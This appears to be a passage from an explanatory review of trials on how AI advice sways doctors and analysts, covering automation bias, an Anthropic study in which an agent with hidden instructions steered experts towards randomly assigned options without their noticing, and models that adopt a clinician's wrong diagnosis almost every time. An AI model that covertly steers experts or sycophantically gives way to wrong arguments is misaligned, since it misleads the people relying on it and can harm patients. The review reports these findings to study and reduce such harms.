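More experienced doctors are less likely to follow bad advice, but they sometimes do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and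 45.5%.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Making doctors more suspicious of all AI output would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

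None of these trials tested errors caused by a tool mishandling an irrelevant detail in a patient's record. Such errors may be harder for a doctor to catch than planted ones, because the same detail can mislead both the doctor and the tool. The cues in the Mount Sinai experiment also misled clinicians, who were working without AI. A doctor who already suspects malaria because of the trip to Nigeria is unlikely to object when the tool gives that diagnosis.

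### A warning light from three other models

A useful warning would make doctors suspicious only of bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families.

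Physicians who had the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both parts together, so the separate effect of the traffic light is unknown. The traffic light also includes a second opinion from three other models, so some of the gain may have come from that extra information rather than from greater care.

Such a light would probably detect errors caused by irrelevant input better when the models don't share those errors. Zhang and colleagues found that invented words affected different questions in different models, so three other models would often disagree with an answer changed by such words. Errors caused by suggestive details would be harder to detect. The Mount Sinai cues misled all 22 models, and the light would be green if the other three models made the same mistake.

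### Advice chosen by a coin flip

An unstable tool can change its recommendation because of a meaningless detail, such as the letter assigned to a diagnosis. The harm depends partly on how readily experts follow arbitrary recommendations, which an October trial measured with 50 professional analysts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial, and the full paper is *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

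The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. Each decision had two defensible options. For example, Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data were clearly against it.

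Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant, but the four earlier choices also affected that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

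Few analysts acknowledged this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A hospital that asks its doctors how much a tool affects them may therefore get very inaccurate answers.

The study did not measure errors, because both options were reasonable in every decision. It also did not test irrelevant input, because the coin flip set the agent's preference directly. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and Wright (2026) suggests in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that experienced farmers might have been less willing to follow the advice. The study used only one task, with invented data.

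*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that an agent without hidden instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent would therefore be fairly stable on this task. The greater risk would be that it steered many analysts towards the same debatable choices.

### When AI advice displaces the patient's history

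A radiologist reading a chest X-ray often has information that an image classifier lacks, such as how long the patient has been coughing. The usual argument for combining people with AI is that the classifier analyzes the image precisely and the radiologist adds this context. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, tests whether radiologists still add it after seeing the AI's prediction.

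In one experiment, researchers varied whether radiologists had the patient's clinical history and whether they had AI predictions, then compared each assessment with a benchmark based on full information. Without AI, the history brought radiologists closer to the benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. With AI predictions, this pattern reversed, and the combination of radiologist and AI moved further from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

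Some loss in the history's value is rational, because if the AI makes the information from the image more precise, the history has less uncertainty to resolve. The researchers used a Bayesian model to calculate how much less the history should contribute, and found that the actual reduction was about 2.6 times as large. In an invented example, if the history reduces a radiologist's error by 10 units without AI and should reduce it by 8 with AI, the rational loss is 2 units. A loss 2.6 times as large would be 5.2 units, leaving a benefit of 4.8.

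Radiologists remained active and did not appear to put in less effort, but they engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction. The loss occurred in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled.

This error differs from dilution because an accurate AI prediction is diagnostic information. But as with dilution, showing the radiologist an additional item weakens the influence of other useful evidence more than it should.

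*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with somewhat different results. Contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

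The two findings are compatible, since a radiologist can give an AI prediction less weight than its accuracy deserves and still read the history less carefully because the prediction is there. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign a case to either a person or the AI rather than to a person assisted by AI. The INSEAD result supports caution about the combination, but it also shows that hospitals would lose the benefit of the history if they left cases to an AI that never receives it.

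### When the doctor's opinion steers the model

Doctors can also influence the tool. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 configurations that varied in the amount of step-by-step reasoning. Each configuration assessed the cases first without and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and suggested next steps. The researchers instructed the models to carry out their own analysis.

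An expert's list of diagnoses, which always included the correct one, made the models include the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying. A list from a hypothetical clinician who had missed the diagnosis lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly fell for Gemini 3 Pro.

A clinician's opinion is usually real evidence, so a tool should give it some weight, but doctors can be misled if they treat the tool's agreement as confirmation. In another of the experiments, a simulated clinician argued against GPT-4o's diagnosis. The model adopted the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when it had been wrong and the clinician was right, and 97% of the time when it had been right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. The likelihood ratio of its agreement after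 such an argument is therefore 100 ÷ 97, or about 1.03. This agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician is right, but a doctor who did not know this could easily feel more certain.

Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering conceded to the clinician about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% to 7% of the time when the clinician was wrong. Their concessions are therefore useful evidence that the clinician is right, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 4. However, they rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments.

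The researchers tested three changes to the prompt to reduce the harm from a misleading list. They put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's opinion, told the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician, or did both. Without these changes, the misleading list lowered GPT-5's rate of including the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1% with reasoning off. Each of the three prompts eliminated that loss, and none removed the benefit of a good list.

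The prompts also made models less likely to repeat dangerous suggestions, but not reliably when the suggestion could kill a patient. Across three models, the share of moderately harmful suggestions that a model repeated in more than half of its runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For potentially fatal suggestions, the share fell from 3.7% to 2.9%. With one prompt, GPT-5 repeated 51.9% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, up from 40.7%. These percentages fit a total of 27 suggestions, so the increase is from 11 to 14 and could easily be chance.

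Lopez and colleagues had more success with these suggestions when they ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all 21 configurations, the models then repeated an average of 5.3% of the potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%. This filtering also discarded about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

### Who chooses the tool's input

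A tool given the whole chart also receives old reports and passing remarks. The doctor could shorten the input by selecting the relevant parts, but the selection may reflect a diagnosis the doctor already has in mind. Similarly, the transcripts in Zuo and colleagues' study passed on part of the patient's bias.

A fixed list of facts for each type of complaint, agreed in advance, would depend less on one doctor's hunch. The results of Lopez and colleagues also suggest recording the doctor's opinion and confidence in a separate field from the findings. In the INSEAD experiment, radiologists made poor use of the clinical history once a prediction was on the screen, which is a reason to give the history to the tool too. That would expose the tool to suggestive details, so a hospital would first have to test how the tool handles them.

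### Who answers first

In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent expressed its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the expert's view first or present the best argument for each option. Asking first may help, but analysts who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases where the agent disagreed.

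Lopez and colleagues recommend the opposite order for models that conform easily, with the model answering before it receives the doctor's opinion. This protects the model's judgment rather than the expert's. A hospital could follow both recommendations by having the doctor and the tool each record an answer before either has access to the other's. Their agreement would then be stronger evidence, though not as strong as agreement between two fully independent judges, because both would have used much of the same record.

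### What the tool shows about its evidence

The Michigan study gives little reason to rely on heatmaps as a safeguard. The radiologists' experience with written explanations suggests that doctors need a reason they can check against the case, and that a list of diagnoses alone may do harm.

A tool could also run a small perturbation test on each patient's data and display the result. For instance, it might show that its estimated probability of malaria is 70% with the trip to Nigeria and 2% without it. The doctor could then judge whether the trip deserved that much influence, without having to interpret a coloured patch or trust the model's account of its own reasoning. None of these trials tested such a display. The tool would have to run the model repeatedly for each patient, and the doctor might still overrate the same detail.

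### Does AI reduce an expert's own dilution?

No trial has directly measured whether AI tools change how much irrelevant details affect experts' judgments. A suitable trial would give experts strong evidence either alone or with irrelevant details, and would give half of each group an AI tool. If the details lowered estimates from 90% to 70% without the tool but only from 90% to 85% with it, the tool would have reduced their effect from 20 percentage points to 5. The cases would need known correct answers to show whether this reduction had made the experts more accurate or merely overconfident.

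The INSEAD experiment comes closest to this design because it varied both the AI prediction and the accompanying information, but that information was the clinical history, which was useful evidence. The Mount Sinai experiment included irrelevant or weak details, but it tested clinicians and models separately.

A tool could plausibly help by giving the doctor a stable estimate that ignores irrelevant details such as the patient's gardening and the daughter's car. It could also do harm if the doctor averages that estimate with the other evidence. If the tool supported the right diagnosis less strongly than that evidence did, averaging would lower the doctor's confidence, as a weaker second sample did for many of Lopes's students.
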